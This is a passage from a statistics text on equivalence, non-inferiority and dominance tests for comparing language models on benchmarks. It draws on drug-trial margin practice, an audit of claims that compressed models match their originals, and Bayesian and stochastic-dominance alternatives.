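On the knowledge benchmark, A's lead is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.47. With a margin of two points, the two one-sided tests (TOST) give statistics of 5.3 and 3.2. The TOST p-value is the larger of their two p-values, 0.0008, so the models are equivalent within two points. With a margin of one point, the second statistic falls to 1.05 and the test no longer shows equivalence.

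A TOST at the 5% level gives the same result as checking whether the two-sided 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside each end of the interval. The table applies a two-point margin to the example suite.

| Benchmark | 90% interval for A's lead | A non-inferior to B | B non-inferior to A | Equivalent |
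|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.6 to 9.4 | Yes | No | No |
| Science | −0.5 to 6.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Mathematics | 2.9 to 7.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent tasks | −4.9 to 10.9 | No | No | No |
| Knowledge | −0.3 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The models do not differ significantly on science, agent tasks or knowledge, but only the knowledge results show that they are equivalent. On agent tasks, the interval extends 7.9 points either side of the estimate, so no result on those 100 tasks could have shown equivalence within a margin narrower than 7.9 points.

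TOST is itself an intersection-union test. To claim equivalence, the tester must reject two possibilities, that the new model is too much worse and that it is too much better. As in other intersection-union tests, neither one-sided test needs a correction for multiple testing.

Schuirmann was arguing against the power approach, a rule then used for generic drugs. It counted two drugs as equivalent if a study found no significant difference and had at least 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. The power requirement excludes very small studies, but the rule still gives perverse results. Suppose the margin is five points and the observed difference is three. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the study has enough power and the difference is not significant, so the drugs count as equivalent, even though the true difference could easily be above five. With a standard error of 0.5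 points, the 90% interval runs from 2.2 to 3.8, which is inside the margin, but the drugs do not count as equivalent because the difference is now significant. TOST gives the opposite, more sensible result in both cases.

### How drug regulators set the margin

When a serious illness already has an effective treatment, giving trial patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a company may have to compare its new drug with the existing one. The main concern in the FDA's guidance on such trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), is that an ineffective drug might pass. If the existing drug saves five patients in a hundred and the margin allows six extra deaths in a hundred, a new drug that does nothing could be declared non-inferior.

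The FDA sets the margin in two steps. $M_1$ is the effect that we can rely on the existing drug to have in the new trial. Statisticians estimate it from earlier placebo-controlled trials, usually taking the cautious end of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. A new drug that falls short of the old one by less than $M_1$ should still be better than a placebo. $M_2$ is the largest part of that effect that doctors would be willing to lose. Choosing it is a clinical judgement, and for drugs that prevent deaths or strokes it is often half of $M_1$.

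The guidance illustrates this with ximelagatran, a blood thinner meant to replace warfarin for people with an irregular heartbeat. Six trials published between 1989 and 1993 had compared warfarin with a placebo. Together they put the risk of stroke or a similar clot on warfarin at 36% of the risk on placebo, with a 95% interval from 25 to 53%. At the cautious end, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1/0.53, or about 1.9, which is $M_1$. Preserving half of the effect on a logarithmic scale gives

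$$M_2 = \sqrt{1.90} \approx 1.38.$$

Trials therefore had to show that ximelagatran raised the risk by less than 38% compared with warfarin. In the SPORTIF V trial of 3,922 patients, 51 people on ximelagatran had a stroke or similar clot, against 37 on warfarin. The risk ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not significant, but the interval extended above 1.38. It also extended above 1.9, so the trial had not ruled out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo.

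The investigators nevertheless published the result as a success, because their protocol set a different margin, two percentage points a year. The observed rates were 1.6% a year on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin, and the upper end of the interval for the difference was about one point. The designers had expected a rate of about 3% on warfarin. At the actual rate of 1.2%, a two-point margin would have allowed a drug that nearly tripled the risk. (A fixed margin on a benchmark has the same weakness near the maximum score, where losing two points can triple the errors.) The FDA did not approve ximelagatran, which could also damage the liver.

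#### Three ways a good margin can fail

A margin based on old trials relies on the *constancy assumption*, that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. This assumption can fail because patients change, other treatments improve and bacteria become resistant. If warfarin prevented fewer strokes in 2003 than in 1990, a margin based on the 1990 effect would be too wide for a 2003 trial.

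A trial also needs *assay sensitivity*, the ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. Drugs look more alike when patients skip their pills or never had the disease, so carelessness makes it harder for a company to show superiority but easier to show non-inferiority. The most direct safeguard, where ethics allow it, is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the existing drug fails to beat the placebo, the trial lacked assay sensitivity.

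The third problem is *biocreep*. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and the next drug is then compared with it, the losses add up. A rule of thumb that the FDA used for antibiotics in the 1990s made this worse because the allowed margin widened as cure rates fell, from 10 points for rates of 90% or more to 15 for rates in the eighties and 20 for rates in the seventies. Starting from a drug that cures 90% of patients, two successive approvals could lower the cure rate to about 65%. The remedy is to compare each new drug with the best existing one.

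European regulators have been more sceptical of deriving a margin from the comparator's effect. In their 2005 guideline on choosing margins, they rejected setting the margin as a fixed proportion of the comparator's advantage over placebo. They argued that if a drug is very effective, losing half its effect is too large a loss to tolerate. The European Medicines Agency released a draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* for public consultation in November 2025.

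### Choosing a margin for a benchmark

$M_1$ has no useful counterpart on a benchmark. The closest thing to a placebo is guessing, which scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. For a comparator that scores 90%, $M_1$ would be about 65 points, and a margin of half that would let a model that scores 58% count as non-inferior, which nobody would accept. $M_1$ is meant to ensure that a new drug does something, which is rarely in doubt for a language model. Testers still have to make the judgement behind $M_2$, which is how much loss is acceptable, and they can base it on at least three things.

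#### Loss to the user

The most defensible way to set the margin is to work out what a drop in performance would cost the model's users. Suppose a company has a model attempt 10,000 software bugs a month, each failure takes up $25 of an engineer's time, and switching to a cheaper model would save $5,000 a month. The company breaks even at 200 extra failures, or two percentage points, so the margin should be less than two points. A company with costlier failures would need a narrower margin. This calculation assumes that a one-point drop on the benchmark means a one-point drop at work, which is only plausible if the benchmark's tasks resemble the company's own.

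#### Run-to-run variation

Some testers prefer to ignore any difference no larger than the variation between runs of one model. That variation can be large. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compressed the same 7-billion-parameter model five times by one method, changing only the random sample of text used to tune the compression. The scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 4.8 points. (This is a different Singh from the critic of Chatbot Arena.)

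However, noise is a poor basis for the margin because it has little to do with harm. A model whose score varies by three points from run to run can also be three points worse on average, and that loss will affect users for as long as they use the model. Margins based on noise also allow larger losses on less precise benchmarks. Two standard errors would be about 10 points on the 100 agent tasks in the example suite and less than one point on the knowledge benchmark, but there is no evidence that users care ten times less about agent tasks.

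Drug regulators do allow a version of this for generic copies of drugs whose absorption varies a lot within the same patient. They widen the permitted difference, reasoning that patients already live with such variation. But they measure the variation between doses in one person, which doesn't depend on the size of the study, and they also limit how far the average may differ.

#### The gap between model generations

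A tester can also treat the comparator's predecessor as the placebo. Suppose the lower confidence bound on the comparator's lead over its predecessor is four points. A margin of two points then requires a cheaper version to keep at least half of that lead. This is the closest match to the FDA's method, and buyers can easily understand it.

Setting the margin at half the gap between model generations works poorly because the gaps differ so much across benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by 92 points on ARC-AGI-3 and by 0.4 on LifeSciBench, so the margins would be 46 points and 0.2 points, even before allowing for noise. A 46-point loss is not negligible, and testing against a 0.2-point margin would need an enormous benchmark. The generation gap works better as an upper limit on a margin chosen for other reasons, since a cheaper version that loses the whole gap is no better than the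 old model.

#### What else carries over

Constancy is easier to secure on benchmarks than in medicine, because a tester can rerun the older model on the same items under the same conditions. The problem returns if the tester takes the old gap from a published table, because the same outputs can get very different scores under different scoring rules. When Singh switched between two answer-extraction filters in a popular testing tool, one model's GSM8K score went from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

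Assay sensitivity, the ability of a test to detect a real difference, matters as much for benchmarks as for clinical trials. If a time limit makes both models fail half of the tasks whatever their ability, a true gap of six points shrinks to three, which may fall inside the margin. Testers can easily check for this problem, as doctors often cannot, by including a model known to be worse by more than the margin, such as an older or smaller one, and confirming that it fails the equivalence test.

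Another risk is biocreep, in which small losses add up over successive non-inferiority tests. A company that compresses a model, speeds it up and then trims it could lose two points at each step and still pass every test if it compares each version only with the one before. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. In safety arguments, the concern would be a gradual rise in capability, with each model slightly more capable than the last one assessed. This matters because EU rules let developers rely on such comparisons under certain conditions.

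### Equivalence claims about compressed models

Model compression shows most clearly how developers use equivalence claims. The most common method, *quantization*, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Developers often call the compressed model "near-lossless" because its scores differ only slightly from the original's.

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, all with public item-by-item results. The models had from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median difference between the two versions' scores was 2.2 points, but the median share of items that only one version got right was 12%, because most of the changes cancelled out. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, and in 128 of those the two versions got different items right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34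 right that the original had missed and missed 34 that the original had got right.

The factor of five depends partly on the length of the benchmarks. If two models are equally accurate overall but one is right and the other wrong on 12% of the items, the median difference between their scores is about 1.9 points on 150 items and 0.2 points on 15,000, purely by chance. More than three-quarters of the 1,707 comparisons cover single MMLU subjects, which average about 250 questions. So part of the 2.2-point median is probably noise, and the ratio would tend to be higher on longer benchmarks. In Singh's own experiment with two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on benchmarks of 1,000 and 14,042 items, the median ratio was 12.7.

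Singh also tested every comparison for equivalence within two points. The results differ between an older collection of compressed models that volunteers published in 2023 and a newer collection from a single company.

| | 2023 collection | Newer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median share of split items | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Equivalent within two points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
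| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

In about seven comparisons out of ten, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. (The columns add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because a few comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent.) Newer compression methods change the answers much less, but most evaluations of them were still too small to show either result.

#### The audit

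Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. One did not meet the inclusion rule. None of the other 16 had a margin stated in advance. Ten were expressed only in words such as "negligible", and six included a number that the developers had measured afterwards. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks it covered, although three came with such results for other tasks.

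Five claims gave too little information to assess, or concerned a kind of score that the method doesn't cover. For the other 11, Singh compared the number of items with the number needed to establish equivalence within two points. Since no source had published a discordance rate, Singh estimated it from similar models. Ten evaluations had enough items. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed an estimated 2,010.

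The audit examines the evidence for the claims, and Singh does not say that any of them is false. Sixteen sources are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Singh had earlier treated each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the number of undersized evaluations to as many as five, but withdrew that analysis because a measured result is not a margin. The more serious finding is that nobody outside these organisations could run the paired test.

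#### How many items a test of equivalence needs

Singh's required numbers of items come from this formula, where $c$ is the discordance rate:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\, c}{m^2}$$

It is meant to give the number of items at which a TOST has 80% power when the models are truly equal. But 0.84 is the wrong value for that purpose. It gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, so each fails 20% of the time. With these numbers of items the two tests can't both fail on the same data, so their failure rates add up to 40%, and the TOST passes only 60% of the time. For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which requires 1.28 in place of 0.84:

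$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\, c}{m^2}$$

The correct numbers are about 1.4 times as large. Singh's formula is right for non-inferiority, which involves only one test, so the original figures remain useful for that claim. The table shows both sets of figures, assuming a two-point margin and the median discordance rate on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Discordance rate | Items for non-inferiority (Singh's figures) | Items for equivalence (corrected) |
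|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BBH | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 |
| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| MATH | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

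With the correction, GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are too few, though they were enough by Singh's figure. The GPTQ paper has 1,838 items, and its requirement rises from 2,010 to about 2,780. If the discordance rate is at the lower quartile of similar comparisons, the requirement rises from 1,364 to about 1,890, so the paper, which had enough items there in Singh's analysis, now falls short across the interquartile range. The other ten evaluations could detect differences of half the margin or less, so they remain large enough at typical discordance rates. The correction also doesn't affect the shares of comparisons that Singh found equivalent, because those come from actual tests and not from the planning formula.

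Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. Establishing equivalence within one point on MMLU takes about 12,000 items, close to the whole benchmark. Singh calculates that the tests would require about four times as many items overall without pairing.

Singh concludes from the table that the number of items needed depends on how often two versions disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is, because MMLU needs almost three times as many items as the harder GPQA. The formula supports the point about disagreement. But judging by the counts of comparisons, all the MMLU results come from the 2023 collection and all the GPQA results from the newer one, so the contrast may largely reflect better compression in the newer collection. A developer testing a modern compressed model should measure the discordance rate on a small sample before planning the full test.

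All these figures assume that the two models are truly equal. A small real difference changes the requirement a lot, as the numbers below show for a discordance rate of 12% and a margin of two points.

| True difference (new model minus old) | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 824 | 7,413 |
| Equal | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 1 point worse | 7,413 | 7,413 |

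A developer who expects the new model to be slightly better should therefore test non-inferiority. Equivalence is the right claim only when an improvement would also be a problem, such as when a researcher wants to swap one model for another without changing the results of a study. Even then, equivalent scores do not guarantee similar answers, as the geography example shows.

### Equivalence tests in practice

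Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give a good example of the method in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They had models turn written rules for routing call-centre customers into executable workflows, and tested whether GPT-5.3-chat, with the help of a compiler, could match more expensive models that worked from a single long prompt. They set a margin of five points in advance and ran paired tests on 635 rules.

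| Comparison | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with compiler, against GPT-5.2 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-chat with compiler, against Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.5 | No |
| GPT-4.1 at its best, against GPT-5.2 | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | No |

For the comparison with Opus 4.6, Iyer and colleagues reported that they had not established equivalence. The difference was not significant (p = 0.067), but they did not take this to mean that the models were equal, as testers often do. The result for GPT-4.1 serves as a check of assay sensitivity, since the same test rejected a model that was clearly worse. The width of the first interval implies that the test had about 80% power to establish equivalence for truly equal models, so 635 rules were just enough. The rules came from templates in seven families, so the result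 holds only for that mix of families.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, asked whether models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. On eight types of puzzle, with 2,400 items in each language, the gaps for 12 models ran from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 in favor of English. All 12 passed a TOST with a margin of 10 points. On three puzzle types that used the same puzzles in both languages, McNemar tests found significant differences for four of the models, none larger than 4.8 points. There is no contradiction in a difference that is both detectable and within the margin. (The evidence for those four differences is itself weak. The smallest p-value was 0.01, and none would survive Holm's correction for 12 models.)

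Choi and colleagues also left out three models that scored below 3% overall. That was sensible, because a model that solves almost nothing in either language will pass any equivalence test.

Their margin is harder to defend. They took it from the benchmark's difficulty levels, which they had adjusted until a reference model scored within 10 points of a target. That tolerance describes how precisely they could set the difficulty and doesn't show that users would be indifferent to a 10-point loss. On the same English puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%. With 2,400 items, the 90% interval for that gap runs from about 5.7 to 9.5 points even without pairing, so these two models would also count as equivalent. For most of the models, the data support a stronger claim than the researchers made, because gaps of one or two points with this many items would pass at a 5-point margin.

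A TOST can also rest on the wrong kind of data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that language models fail at long puzzles because of a limit in their architecture rather than a tendency to stop reasoning too early. Part of its evidence is that telling models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. A TOST with a five-point margin supported the conclusion that the instruction made no real difference.

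That test compared the average scores from three runs. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in the servers and hardware. The test therefore ignored how the result might vary with other puzzles, as did the error bars that Wang criticised. The margin was also as large as the gain that the researchers treated as support for the rival explanation in a related fine-tuning experiment, so a gain of 4.9 points could have counted as no difference.

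Guo and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the result suggestive until someone runs a paired test on individual puzzles. They could not run one because they had not kept results that linked the two conditions. Their conclusion about this instruction is still probably right. They gave each model 5,000 puzzles per condition and made the comparison on the longer ones. GPT-4o scored 28.3% without the instruction and 29.1% with it. Even with 1,000 puzzles per condition and an unpaired test, the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference would be about 4.1 points, below the margin.

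## Weaker claims: no worse anywhere, better on average, or better in distribution

A model rarely beats a serious rival on every benchmark, and most users don't need it to. Someone replacing model B with model A may only want to know that A is not meaningfully worse on any benchmark and is better on at least one. Other users care about the average score, or about how bad a model's worst answers are. These claims need different tests, and the data from the example suite are enough to support some of these weaker claims even though they did not establish strict dominance.

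### No worse anywhere and better somewhere

Medical statisticians have also studied dominance within margins. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority*, point out that treatments are rarely superior on every endpoint. A new drug may work better than the old one while its side effects are no worse. Röhmel, Gerlinger and colleagues, in *On Testing Simultaneously Non-inferiority in Two Multiple Primary Endpoints*, started from a trial of a pain drug in which, for ethical reasons, every patient could also take an established painkiller when needed. An effective drug might therefore reduce either the pain or the use of the painkiller, and either would count as a success if the other outcome was no worse.

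For benchmarks, the test has three steps.

1. On each benchmark, check that the lower bound on A's lead is above $-m_k$, where $m_k$ is the margin. Stop if any benchmark fails.
2. Apply Holm's procedure to the ordinary p-values for superiority.
3. Claim dominance within margins if at least one benchmark survives, and name the ones that do.

The tester can run both parts at the full 5% level. If the claim is false, either A is worse by more than the margin on some benchmark, or A is better on none. In the first case, A passes all the non-inferiority tests at most 5% of the time. In the second, Holm's procedure finds a win at most 5% of the time. The claim requires success in both parts, so the probability of making it falsely is at most 5% in either case. This is Berger's argument for the intersection-union test, with two components instead of five.

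With margins of two points, A passes on coding, science, mathematics and knowledge. It fails on agent tasks, where the lower bound is −4.9 and the p-value for non-inferiority is 0.15. A would have met the second part of the claim easily, since the results on coding and mathematics both remain significant under Holm's procedure. The claim therefore fails only because of the 100 agent tasks, even though A scored higher on them. A margin of five points would let A pass by a tenth of a point, though not under the Bonett–Price method, which puts the lower bound at −5.1. In either case, passing with a margin chosen to fit the result would not be evidence for the claim.

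More tasks would help. The number needed for non-inferiority is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,(c - \delta^2)}{(\delta + m)^2}$$

If the discordance rate is 23% and A's true lead is three points, showing that A is no more than two points worse at agent tasks takes about 570 tasks for 80% power. Showing that A is better takes about 1,570. Needlessly splitting the error rate, with 2.5% for each part of the claim, would raise the 570 to about 720.

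The reduction in sample size is much larger for the whole suite. If the true leads equal those in the sample, the suite has about a 20% chance of establishing dominance within two points, compared with less than 2% for strict dominance. Raising the agent tasks to 700 and the science questions to 400 would bring that 20% to about 80%, for a total of 4,600 items. Strict dominance needed about 19,800 items, mostly to establish a half-point lead on the knowledge benchmark, which is unnecessary with a two-point margin.

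#### Other versions of the test

Bloch, Lai and Tubert-Bitter proposed a test for this kind of claim in 2001. Röhmel's group found that proposal and several others inadequate. Their 2006 abstract describes a procedure much like the one above. It tests non-inferiority on both endpoints, then superiority overall, then superiority on each endpoint, always at the same one-sided level. For the middle step, they considered Holm's method and a test by Jürgen Läuter that uses a standardized sum of each patient's results. Läuter's test generally had more power in their simulations, but Holm's did better when the endpoints were positively correlated and the drug affected one much more than the other.

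Läuter's test can't be applied directly to a suite of benchmarks, because it requires every outcome to be measured on the same patients, and benchmarks don't share items. Holm's procedure requires only the p-values, and it works well when one lead in a release table is far larger than the rest.

Chen and colleagues criticize the existing tests as very conservative when the margins are close to zero. This is expected, because at zero margins the claim becomes strict dominance and the test becomes the conservative intersection-union test. They propose using one adjusted significance level for both parts and report that this has more power at small margins. That is hard to believe given their own formulas. As the margins shrink to zero, the adjusted level for $K$ endpoints falls to $\alpha/K$, which is 1% for five benchmarks. Every endpoint has to pass at that level, while the simpler test requires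 each to pass only at 5%. Any gain from their method should come at intermediate margins, where the adjusted level makes the superiority part easier to pass.

### Better on average

The average is the easiest of these claims to test. With weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 and independent errors, A's average lead and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\, \mathrm{SE}(d_k)^2}$$

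On the example suite with equal weights, A's average lead is 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The p-value is about 0.001 and the lower bound on the lead is 1.6 points, so there is strong evidence that A is better on average. If the true leads equal those in the sample, the test had a 91% chance of establishing this on this suite.

Medical statisticians combine outcomes for the same reason. In *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations*, Ristl, Urach and colleagues (2019) note that pooling the estimated effects on several outcomes can raise power, which matters most when patients are scarce. In *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes*, Lachin (2014) recommends a test designed to detect benefits that are all in the same direction, even when the outcomes have different scales.

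A model can have a higher average and still be much worse on some tasks. Suppose A had scored four points *below* B on the agent tasks, with the other results unchanged. Its average lead would still be 2.1 points, with a p-value of 0.035. This result would mislead a buyer who wanted the model for agent tasks, even though it is statistically sound.

#### The choice of weights

Equal weights are a choice like any other, and the estimate changes a good deal with the weights.

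| Weights | A's average lead | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| In proportion to the number of items | 2.6 | 0.5 | below 0.001 |
| In proportion to precision | 1.3 | 0.4 | below 0.001 |
| 60% on agent tasks, 10% on each of the others | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.13 |

Pooling all 3,798 items into one test weights each benchmark by its number of items, which gives the knowledge benchmark 53% of the weight. Weighting by precision (the inverse of each squared standard error) gives the smallest possible standard error and puts 80% of the weight on knowledge, where A's lead is smallest. Neither set of weights is based on what users care about. With equal weights, two-thirds of the variance comes from the 100 agent tasks, so adding agent tasks is by far the most efficient way to make the average more precise.

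The last row is the only one that fails, and it is the most relevant to someone buying a model to run as an agent. A developer who reports an average should therefore set the weights beforehand and justify them.

#### Are the points worth the same?

Averaging gives a point on one benchmark the same weight as a point on any other. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubted that this makes sense for unrelated tasks, and warned that one outlying result can dominate the average. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 92-point lead over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 would add about three points to its lead in an average over thirty benchmarks, as much as a three-point lead on every benchmark. Demšar made an exception for related problems, such as diagnosing one disease from the records of several hospitals, so averaging over five coding benchmarks is easier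 to defend than averaging over coding, chart reading and robotics.

Dividing each lead by the standard deviation of the paired differences puts the leads on a common scale. The IBM software that Ackerman and colleagues describe reports this *effect size* (Cohen's $d$) with each p-value, as a guide to practical importance. On the example suite, it is 0.13 for coding and 0.02 for knowledge. But the standard deviation depends on how often the two models disagree. If A and B disagreed on only 8% of the coding items instead of 22%, the same six-point lead would have an effect size of 0.22. The gain in solved bugs would be the same, so the effect size is not a reliable measure of what users gain.

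### Wins and ranks across benchmarks

Another approach treats each benchmark as a single observation. Demšar proposed it for machine learning as practiced in the early 2000s, when researchers trained small classifiers on dozens of public data sets to find out which method was better in general. The sample size is the number of data sets, often fewer than 30, however many items each contains.

The *sign test* counts wins. On the example suite its p-value is 0.03, which is the 1/32 chance that A sweeps five benchmarks when the models are equal. (Demšar's table of critical values lists five out of five as significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The two-sided p-value is actually 0.0625, and the values in the table fit a one-sided test.)

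The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which Demšar preferred, also takes some account of size. It works as follows.

1. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs.
2. Add up the ranks of the benchmarks that A won, and separately the ranks of those it lost.
3. Claim that A is better if the sum for the losses is small enough.

Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets, with one version having a setting tuned to the data. The tuned version scored higher on ten, lower on two and the same on two. The ranks add up to 93 in favor of the tuned version and 12 against it. The result is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so tuning helps in general, even though it lowered the score on two data sets.

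With five benchmarks, the Wilcoxon test also gives A a p-value of 1/32, the smallest possible. One loss, however narrow, would raise it to 0.0625. With ten benchmarks, A could lose on four and still be significantly better, as long as the losses were the four smallest differences. The sign test would require nine wins.

#### What a random sample of benchmarks would show

Unlike the item-level tests, these p-values require the benchmarks to be independent draws from some population of tasks, and the conclusion applies to that population. Nobody drew the benchmarks in a release table that way, and several may test nearly the same skill. If a model wins on three coding benchmarks for the same reason, those wins are closer to one observation than to three.

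Even with a perfectly random sample, five wins out of five give an exact 95% lower bound of only $0.05^{1/5}$, or 55%, on the share of such benchmarks that A would win. A tester would need 29 straight wins to show that A would win on more than 90% of them. The sign test therefore supports a claim like "A usually beats B on tasks of this kind", which is useful but much weaker than strict dominance.

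Demšar also objected to counting only the statistically significant wins. If algorithm A beat algorithm B on all of a thousand data sets, never by a significant margin, the wins could not all be luck, even though any one of them could be. His argument holds for the claim that A is better in general, and the partial conjunction tests that Dror and colleagues adapted use the same evidence by combining p-values. The argument is weaker for strict dominance, because a few data sets on which the algorithms are exactly tied would make that claim false but hardly affect the count of wins.

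#### Several models at once

For more than two models, Demšar recommended the *Friedman test*, which ranks the models on each data set and compares their average ranks. Four versions of C4.5 had average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14 over the 14 data sets. The Friedman test was significant, so the four do not all perform alike. The follow-up test for all six pairs required a gap of 1.25 in average rank, and the largest gap was 1.18, so it could not identify which versions differ. A test comparing only the three tuned versions with the untuned original required a gap of 1.16, which the best version just exceeded.

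### Bayesian comparisons

Eleven years later, Demšar had changed his mind about all of these tests. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, urged machine learning researchers to abandon significance tests. Its main objections were that a p-value is not the probability that one method is better, and that with enough data a test will find a difference, however trivial, between any two methods.

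Their alternative starts with a *region of practical equivalence*, the Bayesian counterpart of a margin. They suggest one percentage point either way for classifiers. The analysis divides the probability among three possibilities: the first method is better by more than the region, the second is better by more than the region, or the two are practically equivalent. The researcher draws a conclusion only if one of the three has a probability above 95%. This rule is right for somebody who thinks a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as no conclusion.

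Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, which gave 540 comparisons.

| Significance test | Comparisons | Bayesian conclusion with a one-point region |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 practically different |
| Not significant | 341 | 74 practically equivalent, 267 undecided |

Being able to conclude that two methods are equivalent is a clear advantage over an ordinary significance test, but not over TOST, which uses nearly the same arithmetic. Benavoli and colleagues start by assuming that all differences are equally likely, and they acknowledge that the resulting probabilities numerically match the p-values of the usual test. For instance, the 73% probability that A is better at agent tasks is one minus the p-value of 0.27.

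The table applies the method to the example suite with a region of two points, again assuming that all leads were equally likely beforehand.

| Benchmark | A better by more than 2 points | Within 2 points | B better by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 97% | 3% | below 1% |
| Science | 69% | 31% | below 1% |
| Mathematics | 99% | 1% | below 1% |
| Agent tasks | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Knowledge | below 1% | above 99% | below 1% |

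A is practically better at coding and mathematics, the models are practically equivalent on knowledge, and the other two benchmarks are undecided. Many readers will find this summary more informative than a list of p-values. It shows that the problem with the agent tasks is a lack of data.

Multiplying each benchmark's probability that A is no more than two points worse gives 84% for the whole suite, compared with 58% for strict dominance. The probability of dominance within margins is still below 95%, but someone who has to choose a model today could reasonably act on it.

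#### The next benchmark

Bayesian methods can also treat benchmarks as observations. evaluma's *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective*, a tutorial for a software package, estimates how likely one model is to outperform another on a new data set from the same pool. It uses a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, which assumes that the data sets are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

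For a simpler calculation, suppose all win rates from 0 to 100% were equally likely beforehand. If A then wins on all five benchmarks, the probability that it wins on the next one is 6/7, or about 86%. This assumes that the next benchmark resembles the first five, so the figure doesn't apply if A's developer picked the five benchmarks on which A did best.

The tutorial's own example shows how little ten data sets can reveal. It simulates two models whose scores vary around 72% and 68%, with a standard deviation of nine points between data sets. In the sample, the worse model came out about one point ahead on average. The Bayesian test gave a 60% probability that the worse model was better by more than a point, 38% that the better one was, and 2% that they were equivalent. So it drew no conclusion, which was right, while a ranking by average score would have put the two in the wrong order.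 (The tutorial describes this as substantial probability of equivalence, but 2% is almost none.)

The tutorial calls the width of the region the most consequential choice in the analysis. It recommends repeating the calculation with half and twice the chosen width, and reporting all three results if the conclusion changes.

### Better in distribution

All the claims so far concern average scores, on one benchmark or several. But two models with the same average can differ in how often they give terrible answers. *Stochastic dominance*, a concept from economics, compares the whole distribution of scores. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied it to choosing between models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*.

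The definitions use quantiles. Let $Q_A(p)$ be the score that a share $p$ of A's answers fall at or below. Model A dominates B in the *first order* if

$$Q_A(p) \ge Q_B(p) \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so that A's worst answers are at least as good as B's worst, its middling answers at least as good as B's middling ones, and so on. It dominates in the *second order* if

$$\int_0^p Q_A(t)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^p Q_B(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } p,$$

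so that the average of A's worst 5% of answers is at least as high as the average of B's worst 5%, and the same holds for the worst 10%, the worst half and every other share. Anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer a model that dominates in the first order. Second-order dominance is weaker, and should persuade anyone who is also averse to risk.

Suppose graders score four answers from each of two models, C and D, and we sort the scores from worst to best.

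| | Worst | Second | Third | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's scores | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| D's scores | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C's running total | 4 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| D's running total | 1 | 7 | 14 | 22 |

Both models average 5.5. Neither dominates the other in the first order, because C is ahead in the first column and behind in the other three. C dominates in the second order, because its running total is never behind. A cautious user would choose C because none of its answers is disastrous.

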